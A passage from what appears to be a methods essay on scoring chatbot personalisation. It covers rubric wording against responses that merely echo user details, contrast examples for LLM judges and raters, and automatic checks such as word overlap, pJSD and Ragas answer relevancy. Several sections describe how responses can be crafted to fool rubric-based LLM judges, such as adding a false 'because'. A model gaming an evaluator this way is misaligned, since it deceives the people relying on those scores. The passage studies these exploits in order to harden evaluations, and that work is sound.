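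The paper also proposes an "over-personalization tax", the idea that models may overdo personalisation more as they get better at using what they know, especially with added memory. The results only partly support this, because adding a memory module affected models differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

An applicability condition deals with irrelevance but not the other three forms. A scorer can't detect fatigue in a single response, because the tenth mention of someone's love of hiking looks the same as the first. Revealing a sensitive fact may be inappropriate even when the fact is relevant. These problems need their own criteria. Details also go out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* separates lasting preferences from short-term ones, such as an interest tied to a trip. A holiday that ended last month shouldn't make the criterion apply.

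The first of two practical choices is who decides whether the criterion applies. The decision depends only on the user's message and any stored memory, so a person can make it once per question, before seeing any responses. That prevents a judge from choosing "not applicable" to excuse a poor response. Using a person is also safer than relying on an LLM, since the LLMs that Zhang, Liu and August tested marked far more user attributes as relevant than people did.

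The other choice is how "not applicable" affects the score. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a criterion about code gives 0 if the user didn't ask for code. If a rubric averages four items and scores one that doesn't apply as 0, a perfect answer about grams and ounces would get 0.75. This doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same question, but it lowers the average of any chatbot whose users ask many factual questions. Removing the item and dividing by three raises the answer's score to 1.00.

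### Whether judges follow the wording

Wording a criterion carefully only helps if the judge applies it. Feuer and colleagues tested whether judges do this by having them compare responses on the five criteria mentioned earlier and then give an overall verdict. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the verdict from the five scores. If a judge combined its own scores consistently, the model should have predicted the verdict well.

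| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the five scores did not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of the variation in weights could be legitimate, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject. The models are also old, and current judges may do better. Still, it is easy to avoid the problem by collecting a verdict on each criterion and adding them up in code. Otherwise, a judge that gives B no credit for specificity could still reward its opening in the overall verdict.

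Longer instructions to a model judge may not help much. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, McKenna and colleagues compared four levels of guidance: no prompt, a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion, and a full rubric for that criterion. With no prompt, they used the model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the model. They checked each method against human ratings on 34 measures of quality. Detailed instructions had limited benefits, and GPT-4 agreed well with human ratings without them. Perplexity often did better than the general request.

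Drafts 2 and 4 may still differ in how well they work. Perplexity may be a decent guide to whether text is fluent, but it doesn't measure whether £1,800 follows from Priya's savings. Murugadoss and colleagues found that judging relevance or logical correctness took larger, more capable models, and specificity is closer to those qualities than to fluency. They also evaluated judges by their agreement with people. If people reward echoing, a judge that follows draft 4 faithfully will agree with them less.

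Roy and colleagues' results raise the same difficulty. They tested seven sets of reusable criteria on preferences that people had recorded, and compared each with giving the judge no rubric. When the judge gave a single verdict, the best set for each judge beat no rubric by less than a percentage point:

| Judge | No rubric | Best of seven rubric sets | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% |
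| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 67.0% | 63.6% |

A poor rubric hurt more than a good one helped. Human-written rubrics made a much larger difference in *RubricBench*, probably because they were specific to each question and because the pairs were chosen to mislead a judge that relied on appearances. A pair in which one response echoes the user's details and the other engages with them is of this kind. The wording of a criterion is therefore likely to matter more for echoing than the small gains on ordinary preferences suggest, although neither study tested echoing directly.

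### Attacking the criterion before using it

Roy and colleagues also measured how easily a response can exploit a criterion. One LLM is given the criterion and writes 500 responses meant to score well while violating its purpose. A second LLM scores them out of 10. A third, which isn't shown the scores, judges whether each high-scoring response is genuine or an exploit. The "Verified Fool Rate" is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and are judged to be exploits.

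The criteria that Roy and colleagues extracted from human preferences had an exploit rate of 46.4%. Repairing their wording lowered the rate to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement between judges (alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519). A more aggressive repair lowered the rate to 29.9% but also lowered alpha to 0.488. The exact rates are uncertain because the third LLM makes mistakes. In a check on 42 responses, it flagged 22 as exploits, and human annotators confirmed 16 of those.

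High agreement between judges did not prevent criteria from being exploited. One set of criteria for HH-RLHF had an alpha of 0.805 but a fool rate of 68.7%. Precise criteria were often easier to exploit than vague ones such as "helpfulness". Roy and colleagues think this is because a precise criterion gives the attacker a clear target. Draft 3 has this weakness, because a chatbot can make advice that suits everyone appear to depend on a user's details by putting "because you work nights" in front of it.

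Their repairs come from a fixed list of seven, most of which have already appeared here in some form:

| Repair | How it applies to a specificity criterion |
|---|---|
| Replace abstract wording with something observable | Draft 2 becomes draft 3 |
| Add a condition for when the criterion applies | Draft 4's opening |
| Add a "do not reward" clause | No credit for naming details alone |
| Split the criterion | Separate items for grounding and substance |
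| Cap the score if there is a serious flaw | A limit for responses that invent user details |
| Stop other items from compensating | Substance as a precondition |
| Describe a known exploit | No credit for a false "because" |

One of their repaired criteria, for appropriate language, denies credit for "echoing the prompt's jargon without demonstrating understanding". To keep repairs from piling up, they also limit each criterion to 150 words, one condition for when it applies and two clauses against gaming. Draft 4 has 64 words and is well within these limits.

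*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to improve rubrics written for a single question. An LLM writes a response that passes every item but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another LLM then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one item and a reviewer confirms that the other valid items remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

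The finished rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.09% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and rubrics that an LLM wrote in one attempt reached 70.11%. The system's accuracy fell to 71.69% when it looked for weaknesses without writing out a bad response, and to 72.80% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric.

A person can do the same for draft 4 in an afternoon. One way to attack it is to add to B the earlier direct-debit advice, with its false "because". This should fail, but a careless judge might pass it. Adding "Attaching a detail to advice that would suit anyone does not count" brings the criterion to 76 words and uses up the second clause against gaming.

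Another attack is to add the sentence "Your savings are larger than your debt" to B. This inference depends on two details, would change if either changed enough, and has some bearing on the question, so the expanded B passes draft 4 fairly, although Priya still has to decide whether she can spare the money. If that seems too generous, the criterion could have three levels, with 0 for no engagement, 1 for a relevant inference and 2 for a detail that helps to settle the recommendation. The expanded B would get 1, and C and D would get 2. However, a third level gives scorers another boundary to disagree about.

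After each change, the author should score A to D again before repeating the matched-pair test, because wording that excludes another echoing response may also exclude D.

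## How to choose contrast examples for judges and raters

Even a carefully worded criterion leaves some cases unclear. Draft 4 gives no credit for paraphrasing a detail, but a judge could read it and still not recognise that "nearly a quarter of the balance" only paraphrases Priya's 24%. A contrast example settles such a case by pairing a scored response with a similar one that deserves a different score. A team can put these examples in an LLM judge's prompt or have human raters practise on them.

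Any difference between the two responses could explain their scores, so a badly chosen pair can teach judges and raters the wrong distinction.

### Contrast sets

Contrast examples come from work on testing language models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) worried about accidental clues in test data. In one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A model can use such words to score well without understanding either sentence.

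Gardner's team remedies this by editing a test item slightly, so that the right answer changes but most of the wording, including any accidental clue, stays the same. For example, one item has a picture of two chow dogs face to face and a correct caption. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the caption false. A contrast set is a group of such edits around one item, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. The team made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests.

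Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed the task write the edits, because software that could reliably change an item's correct label would already have to be able to do the task. They also advise against looking at a model's mistakes while writing, since the set would then fit that model's quirks. They note that the method can show that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but not that it draws it correctly everywhere.

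They used their contrast sets only for testing. A team that also shows some of them to a judge as examples needs other sets to test with.

### Building a set of four

Priya's original responses aren't ideal as examples. B has 63 words, C has 47 and D has 40, and B hedges where C and D open with a firm recommendation. A better set comes from one question and these steps:

1. Write an engaged answer that names the details it uses. C will do.
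2. Write an echoing answer that names the same details, with the same length, tone and format. Its advice should suit anyone.
3. Write an engaged answer that reaches the same conclusions without naming the details. This is D with a few extra words.
4. Write an echoing answer that only paraphrases the details.
5. Check all four with the deletion and swap tests, then give each a score and a one-sentence reason.

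| Answer | Text | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing, verbatim | Clear expensive debt first. You have £6,000 in savings and a balance of £4,200 at 24%. Expensive debt usually costs more each month than savings earn, so it makes sense to pay it down before you save more, as long as you keep something back for emergencies. | Fail. The advice would be the same for anyone with an expensive debt. |
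| Echoing, paraphrased | Clear expensive debt first. You have thousands of pounds put by and thousands more owing on a card that charges nearly a quarter in interest. Expensive debt usually costs more than savings earn, so pay it down before you save more, but keep something back for emergencies. | Fail. It rewords her finances and concludes nothing from them. |
| Engaged, with mentions | Pay it off now, in full. At 24%, a balance of £4,200 costs you about £1,008 a year, or £84 a month. Taking the money from your £6,000 leaves £1,800 for emergencies, and the £84 you stop losing each month can go towards building that back up. | Pass. The £1,800 and the advice to pay in full depend on her savings and her debt. |
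| Engaged, no mentions | Pay it off now, in full. The interest comes to about £1,008 a year, or £84 a month. You will still have £1,800 left over for emergencies once the card is clear, and the £84 you stop losing each month can go towards building that back up. | Pass. The £1,800 and the advice to pay in full depend on her savings and her debt. |

Each answer has three sentences and 47 words. The two engaged answers have the same reason because the criterion should treat them alike. A reason such as "uses her details well" would be worse than none, since a judge could read it as praise for mentioning them.

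An LLM can draft the echoing answers, which are the tedious part to write. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt for a response that "looks plausible to a casual reader" but is substantively worse than the original, without any sign that it is worse. A prompt for echoing answers should be narrower. It could tell the LLM to keep every user detail, remove everything that depends on those details, and leave the length and tone unchanged. A person still has to run the two tests on the result.

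### What a judge could learn from each pair

Suppose a judge sees only the original B and C, with B marked as a fail and C as a pass. C is meant to pass because its advice depends on Priya's details. But C is also shorter, names fewer details and starts with its recommendation, and any of these differences would explain the verdicts. Both responses name her savings, debt and interest rate, so the judge could also conclude that a good response names the details and then draws a conclusion from them, in which case it would fail D.

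If the judge sees only B and D, the response that fails has eight mentions and the one that passes has none. The simplest conclusion is that mentions are bad, which would lead the judge to fail C. This pair is tempting because it has the strongest contrast, but it could easily produce the fault that comparing C and D is meant to catch.

The table shows which rules would give the right verdicts on each group of examples.

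| Rule the judge might adopt | B and C | B and D | The set of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if a recommendation or inference depends on a detail | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Pass if the response names details and draws something from them | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Fail if the response names any details | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Fail if it names more than three details | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
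| Pass the shorter response | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Pass if it gives a figure the user did not supply | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Showing B, C and D together would rule out the second and third rules but not the fourth or fifth, so the four examples also match in length and number of details.

Nothing so far rules out the last rule, because all the engagement in Priya's case is arithmetic. Another example about money probably wouldn't help, but a set from a different domain would. For example, Ruth, an invented user, taught chemistry for nine years, spent four years caring for her father, and wants to know how to open a cover letter for a teaching job. An echoing answer could repeat all this and advise her to sound enthusiastic. An engaged answer could tell her to explain the gap in a single sentence before describing her best lesson. That advice contains no figures, but it would make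 no sense if she had never stopped teaching.

Gardner's all-or-nothing measure is useful for the held-out sets. A judge that fails every response naming or paraphrasing a user detail gets three of Priya's four answers right. Its accuracy is 75%, but it gets none of the sets entirely right. The measure is also strict. A judge that made independent mistakes on 10% of answers would get all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the team should look at which answers it gets wrong before attributing the errors to a particular rule.

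### Which sets to show and which to keep

A team might write ten sets in ten domains, show the judge three and keep seven for testing. The team should split the sets by domain, because a judge that had seen Priya's C could easily judge her D. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of stories written by LLMs, used similar proportions, setting aside 20% of 97 human-rated stories as possible examples and checking the judge against the other 80%.

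To get a varied selection, the study grouped the stories by score and took representative ones from the groups. This would work badly for specificity alone, because generic and echoing answers both deserve the lowest score. They would land in the same group, and the selection might include no echoes. Choosing examples by type of answer is better.

Most of the examples should be clear cases on which trained raters agree. One or two borderline cases can then show what separates a pass from a fail, such as the advice to set up a direct debit "because you work nights", which fails. The examples should also include a question that doesn't call for personal details, such as one about grams and ounces, marked "not applicable". Otherwise, the judge may treat every question as calling for them.

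### Why a generic answer is a poor contrast

Most of the worse personalised answers in existing benchmarks fail in ways other than echoing user details. This limits their use as contrast examples, although the benchmarks contain thousands of better and worse answers and reusing them would save a lot of work.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,298 test cases built around 200 invented users. For each question, an LLM wrote one answer using the relevant parts of the user's profile, a second with 80% of the profile hidden, and a third with no profile. Nine people judged which answer was the most helpful and the best fit for the user. Each easy case pairs the winning answer with one that is more general or doesn't suit the user. For the medium and hard cases, four models rewrote answers to produce versions of similar quality, and the nine people chose between random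 pairs. Pairs with agreement (kappa) above 0.6 became medium cases, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 became hard cases. The researchers dropped the rest.

The prompt for making an answer worse lets the LLM either make it more generic or make it vaguer and less helpful. Neither method keeps the user's details while removing their effect. In one medium case, the better answer suggests philosophy books the user found in old bookshops on Fuzhou Road and the worse one suggests "philosophical reading materials", so a judge that counted mentions of the user's details would get this right.

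Tao and colleagues also trained small reward models, and the results show both the uses and the limits of such pairs. One version learned from 3,632 pairs that differed in general helpfulness. The other learned from those pairs plus 10,000 more, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the better answer with the user's profile and a model without the profile wrote the worse one. The table gives both versions' accuracy on questions written for particular users, where guessing would score 50%.

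| Base model | Easy, helpfulness pairs only | Easy, with profile pairs added | Hard, helpfulness pairs only | Hard, with profile pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.6% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 71.7% | 88.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

The extra pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points on the easy cases but by only 2 to 4 on the hard ones, where both answers may be tailored to the user. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since even the best of the large models scored only 71.3% on the hard cases. But we would expect this pattern if the reward models had mostly learned to tell whether an answer contained anything about the user. Length may have helped too, since a separate reward model rated the better answer as wordier in 84% of the easy cases and 61% of the hard ones.

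The benchmark penalises some clumsy mentions. Its instructions were to avoid answers that force in profile information, and one losing answer about action films awkwardly brings in the user's bike and physics notebook. Cases like this would be worth collecting as examples, though they aren't quite echoes, because the answer elaborates on the details.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that met a list of the user's particular needs and another that deliberately avoided them. On a five-point scale, human annotators gave the better answers at least 4.84 on average for meeting those needs and the worse ones no more than 1.49. The gap in general quality was much smaller, although the worse answers were also somewhat less helpful (4.30 to 4.55, against 4.89 to 4.97). This contrast is cleaner than one made with a vague answer, but the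 worse answers ignore the user's needs, whereas an answer that echoes the user's details appears to address them.

Ma and colleagues ran two checks worth copying. They trained simple classifiers to identify the better answers from style alone, using either common function words or measures such as length and punctuation. The classifiers were 61–65% accurate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers. They also paraphrased every answer and rescored it. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models weren't relying heavily on particular phrases. With only ten sets, a team can skip the classifier and check whether length, layout or the number of figures predicts the verdicts.

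### Whether examples help an LLM judge

The evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns echoing. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), giving LLM judges examples of human judgments for each possible score barely improved their agreement with people. There were a few exceptions, including Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of fluency in one set of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. The paper suggests that the examples may have made the prompts too long for the models to follow. The models it tested are old, and current ones handle long prompts far better.

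More recently, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models with a bare prompt, a short prompt with three or four examples, and a long prompt with more examples, detailed scoring rules and a reasoning procedure. For rating how positive or negative a sentence was, the prompt made no real difference, and agreement with people was about 0.96 (Krippendorff's alpha) in every case. For toxicity, which is more subjective, agreement rose from 0.910 with the bare prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one. Much of that gain came from clearing up confusion over a scale that ran from −3 to 3. The examples also came with fuller instructions, so the study doesn't show how much either contributed.

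In their third task, judges marked answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and varied little between prompts, but the kind of mistake changed. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of errors under the bare prompt and 52.4% under the long prompt. With about 21 errors in 600 answers, that is roughly 17 wrong answers accepted and 4 right answers rejected under the bare prompt, compared with 11 and 10 under the long prompt.

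If fewer echoes pass after a team adds examples, the judge may only have become stricter overall, as D'Souza's small judge did. The examples should include as many passes as failures, and the team should check for both wrong passes and wrong failures.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally recommend minimal prompts because most design choices made little difference. They found that these choices mattered more for subjective tasks, and judging specificity is probably more like judging toxicity than checking an answer against a key. They didn't vary the order of the examples. A cautious team would mix passing and failing examples, then reshuffle them and check whether the verdicts on the test sets change.

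### Deriving a criterion from the pairs

An LLM can also write the criterion after reading contrasting responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *OpenRubrics*. They prompted an LLM to list the user's explicit requirements, find concrete reasons why the preferred response was better, and turn each reason into a general principle. Items that still mentioned a particular fact or name were invalid. The LLM then compared the responses again using the finished rubric, and the researchers discarded rubrics that didn't reproduce the original preferences. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same kind of check.

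A model trained on these rubrics averaged 70.1% on tests of choosing the better response, while its untrained base model, writing its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%. The 12.4-point gain comes from the whole system, including the training and filtering, so it doesn't show how much the contrasts alone contributed.

The check doesn't stop an LLM from deriving a false criterion. From B and D, it might derive "The response avoids restating the user's details", which passes because it correctly prefers D. Using more responses may not remove this criterion. Comparing each echoing answer in Priya's set of four with each engaged one gives four comparisons. The false criterion gets the two with the engaged answer without mentions right, and can't decide the other two. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric that gets at least half of its comparisons right, and then keep only those comparisons. The false criterion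 could survive this process, while the comparisons that expose it would be discarded. The team should require a specificity criterion to get every comparison right.

Other prompts carry different risks. *QUBRIC* (2026) tells its LLM that content found in both the better and worse responses is probably essential and should become a critical item. B and C both state Priya's savings, debt and interest rate, so this rule could produce a criterion that requires those details, which D would fail. *SibylSense* (2026) tells its LLM to avoid criteria that both responses satisfy and to look for differences that recur across several pairs. This is much safer here if the pairs include engaged answers of both kinds.

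The preferences themselves may also be biased. *OpenRubrics* used reward models, including a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, to decide which responses to its science and medical questions were better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, that family of reward model chose answers with memories far more often than users did. If a reward model favours echoes, a criterion derived from its choices could favour them too. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may inherit biases from the models and data behind them.

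### Examples for human raters

Human raters can use the same sets in two ways. One is a behaviourally anchored scale, an idea from staff appraisal, in which a sample of behaviour defines each point. For the three-level version of the criterion, the anchors could be:

| Score | Anchors |
|---|---|
| 0 | Response A and both echoing answers |
| 1 | An echoing answer that adds "Your savings are larger than your debt" |
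| 2 | Both engaged answers |

It is important to include several example answers with the same score. If the only example of a 0 were a generic answer, a rater might reasonably think that an answer that only echoes the user's details deserved a 1.

The other is frame-of-reference training, in which raters score sample responses, compare their scores with reference scores and the reasons for them, and then repeat with new samples. The two clinicians who learned to score motivational interviewing trained similarly. For specificity, the first round could use Priya's set and the second Ruth's. A rater who fails C in the first round has probably decided that mentioning user details is bad, and is easier to correct then than after scoring 500 responses.

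This kind of training makes raters agree with whoever wrote the reference scores, who may be wrong. At least two people should score the sets independently before anyone uses them for training. An answer they can't agree on is useful for discussion but shouldn't be an anchor.

### An experiment that would test this

No published study appears to have tested whether contrast examples stop a judge from rewarding echoes. The experiment would be fairly cheap. It would give the same judge the same criterion under six conditions, with twelve scored answers in each condition that uses examples:

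| What the judge sees besides the criterion | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting point |
| Extra explanation as long as the examples | Whether a longer prompt is enough |
| Generic answers and engaged answers with mentions | Whether ordinary personalisation pairs leave the reward for echoing in place |
| Echoing answers and engaged answers with mentions | Whether the judge starts to require mentions |
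| Echoing answers and engaged answers without mentions | Whether the judge starts to penalise mentions |
| Three full sets of four | Whether the sets remove the reward for echoing without either side effect |

The judge would then score the same new questions from other domains in every condition, using the matched-pair test for echoing and the comparisons of A with D and C with D. If the differences between two conditions have a standard deviation of 1.0, 160 questions would give a 95% interval of about ±0.16 points, narrow enough to detect a drop in the echo effect from 0.4 to 0.1.

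The experiment should repeat each condition with several selections of examples, because a result from twelve answers could depend on one odd choice. It should also use several judge models, since the choice of model was the largest source of variation in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. A parallel version could randomly assign human raters to receive the criterion alone or with practice on the sets. If the full sets worked no better than the extra explanation, a team could leave them out of the judge's prompt and use them only for testing.

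## How to check for restatement automatically

Matched pairs and contrast sets test a judge on responses written for the purpose. A team may also want to know how often its chatbot echoes user details in ordinary use, where there could be thousands of responses, too many to apply the deletion and swap tests by hand. Software can do some of this work. The checks that need the least computation count shared words, and the most informative ones generate new answers, but all of them make mistakes.

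### Word overlap

The simplest check is the share of a response's words that also occur in the user's message. Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, use this formula to study how speakers repeat each other:

overlap = words in the reply that also occur in the earlier turn ÷ all words in the reply

Calculating the overlap for Priya requires her exact words. Suppose she wrote, "I'm Priya, a night-shift nurse in Leeds with two children. I have £6,000 in savings and owe £4,200 on a credit card at 24% interest. Should I pay off the card?" Response B has 63 words, and 28 of them occur in her message, so its overlap is 44%. The table gives the overlap for the other responses and for the two 47-word echoing answers from the contrast set. The second column leaves out function words such as "a" and "the". The third gives the share of Priya's words that the response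 repeats, again without function words.

| Response | Overlap, all words | Overlap, no function words | Share of Priya's words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | 19% | 16% | 13% |
| B: echoing | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| C: engaged, with mentions | 28% | 17% | 25% |
| D: engaged, by tacit use | 25% | 11% | 13% |
| Echoing, verbatim (47 words) | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Echoing, paraphrased (47 words) | 21% | 15% | 31% |

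All three measures easily pick out B, which recites everything, but they do much worse on the shorter echoes. When all words are counted, both 47-word echoes score below C and D, so any limit low enough to catch them would also catch the two engaged answers. Leaving out function words moves the verbatim echo above C, but the paraphrased one stays below it because "Thousands of pounds put by" shares no content words with "£6,000 in savings", while C has to repeat three of Priya's figures to show its sums.

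The reversed measure does better here because it puts all three echoing answers above C. The margin is only six points, though, and one more input in C's calculation would eliminate it.

Molnar and colleagues also measure how specific a repeated phrase is to its context. They divide its frequency in that context by its frequency in general and take the base-2 logarithm. If "Leeds" is a thousand times as common in Priya's message as in users' messages overall, it scores about 10, and if "card" is four times as common, it scores 2. Weighting the overlap this way would stop a response from looking like an echo just because it discusses credit cards. It still wouldn't show whether the response used a detail, and in this case the highest-weighted word is the one that matters least to the answer.

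### Does the reply depend on this message?

A more ambitious approach is to test whether a reply could have followed some other message. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents such a measure for teachers. Uptake means building on what the other person has said by repeating it, rewording it, answering it or asking for more.

Their measure uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which quantifies how different two probability distributions are. Here, one distribution is the replies that really follow a student's remark *s*, and the other is replies drawn at random. A classifier learns to estimate *P*(*t*, *s*), the probability that *t* is the real reply to *s*. The score for one reply is then:

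pJSD(*t*, *s*) = ½ [log *P*(*t*, *s*) + average of log(1 − *P*(*t*′, *s*))] + log 2

where the *t*′ are random replies. The paper prints a minus sign before the ½, which would give the lowest scores to the replies that depend most on the remark, so it is probably a misprint. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 if the classifier gives every reply a probability of 0.5, and it approaches log 2, or about 0.69, if the classifier can always tell.

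To train the classifier, Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 259,000 real exchanges, each paired with three random replies. They then tested the score on 2,246 exchanges from primary school maths lessons. Three trained raters had marked each exchange as low, medium or high in uptake. The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched the raters' average.

| Measure | Rank correlation with raters |
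|---|---|
| Share of the teacher's words that came from the student | 0.440 |
| Share of the student's words that the teacher repeated | 0.523 |
| pJSD | 0.540 |

The difference between the last two is statistically significant but tiny, given that one takes a line of code and the other took 13 hours of training. Repetition did well because the raters often counted it as uptake. For example, when a student said, "There's not enough seeds," a teacher who repeated the sentence and then asked how the student could tell got a high rating.

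Online tutoring is closer to a chatbot's situation. In 4,604 written, one-to-one sessions, students were slightly more satisfied when their tutor's replies had higher pJSD scores (standardised coefficient 0.069). Repetition had no significant relationship with satisfaction (0.008), although in classrooms it had predicted teaching quality about as well as pJSD did. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating a remark in a classroom ensures that everyone has heard it, whereas two people writing to each other can assume that their words have been read. This presumably applies to Priya and her chatbot too.

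It would be a mistake to conclude that pJSD detects engagement. In a separate set of telephone conversations, pJSD gave much higher scores than word overlap to answers and rewordings, but it scored plain repetition about the same. An echo is excellent evidence of which message a reply belongs to. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish the real reply to Priya from replies to other people with credit card debts, and gives each of those other replies a probability of 0.1. With made-up but plausible probabilities for the four responses, the scores are:

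| Response | Probability of being the real reply | pJSD |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.29 |

B ranks first because nobody else in the pool is a nurse in Leeds. D ranks third because the classifier would have to subtract £4,200 from £6,000 to recognise the £1,800. The measure is unsuitable for penalising echoes, but it is useful for finding tacit use because it separates D from A, which a count of mentions cannot do.

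It is important that the random replies come from people with similar questions, because if the pool covered every subject, the classifier could recognise A just from the word "debt". Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, deal with a similar problem in group work, where remarks resemble each other because everyone is working on the same task. They measure how similar a remark is to the turns that follow it, then subtract its average similarity to turns sampled from elsewhere in the conversation. For a chatbot, the team could measure the similarity between Priya's message and its reply, then subtract the average similarity between her message and answers to other debtors. A reply would then get no credit for merely staying on topic, but it would again get credit for echoing her details.

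The original measure is available in *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), an open-source library for analysing classroom talk. The measure's classifier was trained on lessons, tutoring and telephone calls, so it would need retraining on chatbot conversations before its scores were useful.

### Answer relevancy in Ragas

Some popular metrics go further and reward restatement by construction. The clearest case is answer relevancy in Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, wanted to check whether an answer addressed the question without needing a correct answer to compare it with. Their solution was to work backwards:

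1. An LLM reads only the answer and writes questions that it could be answering.
2. An embedding model turns the original question and each new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the original question and the new ones, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy* still describes this method, with three generated questions by default. The premise is that someone can reconstruct the question from a good answer. In the page's example, someone asks where France is and what its capital is. The questions generated from "France is in western Europe" are only about location, so that answer scores lower than one that also mentions Paris.

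But the easiest way to let someone reconstruct a question is to repeat it. An LLM given B could write, "Should a night-shift nurse in Leeds with £6,000 in savings pay off £4,200 at 24%?", which is almost exactly what Priya asked. An LLM given D might write, "Should I pay off my card if it costs me £84 a month?" If B's three questions had similarities of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, B would score 0.92. If D's had 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66, D would score 0.70, despite being the much better answer. These figures are invented, but the method does favor answers that repeat the question.

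Checking for noncommittal answers is a partial safeguard. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation that copies the Ragas prompt, explains that the score becomes 0 if the LLM flags the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. A copy of such a prompt in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* defines noncommittal answers as evasive, vague or ambiguous, like "I don't know". This check might catch a response that only repeated Priya's question, but it would probably miss B, which goes on to give definite general advice.

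The published tests of the metric don't cover this failure. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each of 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. Ragas agreed with human annotators about which answer was more relevant 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT scored the answers out of 10. That is decent evidence that the metric detects missing content, but none of the weaker answers were restatements. *ARES* (2023), a rival tool that trains its own judges, reports beating Ragas by 14.4 percentage points on answer relevance. Greater accuracy wouldn't help here, because B is relevant to Priya's question but not specific to her.

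*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman et al., 2024) tested Ragas on 715 technical questions at Ericsson. In one configuration, answer relevance averaged 0.90 when the system retrieved the right passage and 0.88 when it retrieved the wrong one, while factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.22. This is partly because answer relevance isn't meant to measure accuracy, but it means a mostly wrong answer can still score high. Average answer relevance also ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the models used, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things in different setups.

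### Words copied from an exam question

Automatic marking of essays and short answers can have the same weakness, because a student who knows nothing can still copy from the question. Suppose an exam question is "Why did the fish in the lake die after the factory released warm water?" and the model answer is "Warm water holds less oxygen, so the fish suffocated." A crude marking program counts how many of the model answer's seven main words appear in the student's answer.

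| Student's answer | Words matched | Words matched, excluding the question's words |
|---|---|---|
| "The fish died because the factory released warm water." | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| "Heat drives out the oxygen, and they couldn't breathe." | 1 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

The first student only restates the question but gets three times as many marks as the second. Excluding words that appear in the question reverses the ranking, but this correction is also crude. The second student still gets only a quarter of the marks for a good answer. In a longer essay, the correction would also ignore legitimate uses of the question's vocabulary, such as the word "fish" in a discussion of the fish.

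A program grading an exam can use the model answer to identify what a response should add to the question. Most requests for advice have no model answer, but a criterion written for the particular question serves a similar purpose, such as whether the response works out how much Priya would have left for emergencies. Without such a criterion, the team needs a judge to assess what the response adds.

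### Automating the deletion test

An LLM and a few lines of code can run the deletion test:

1. Give an LLM the user's message and the response. Ask it to list the exact phrases that only repeat or paraphrase user details.
2. Delete those phrases with code.
3. Have the LLM repair the grammar, and use code to check that the repaired text contains no new names or figures.
4. Score the original and the stripped response with the usual judge, in separate calls.

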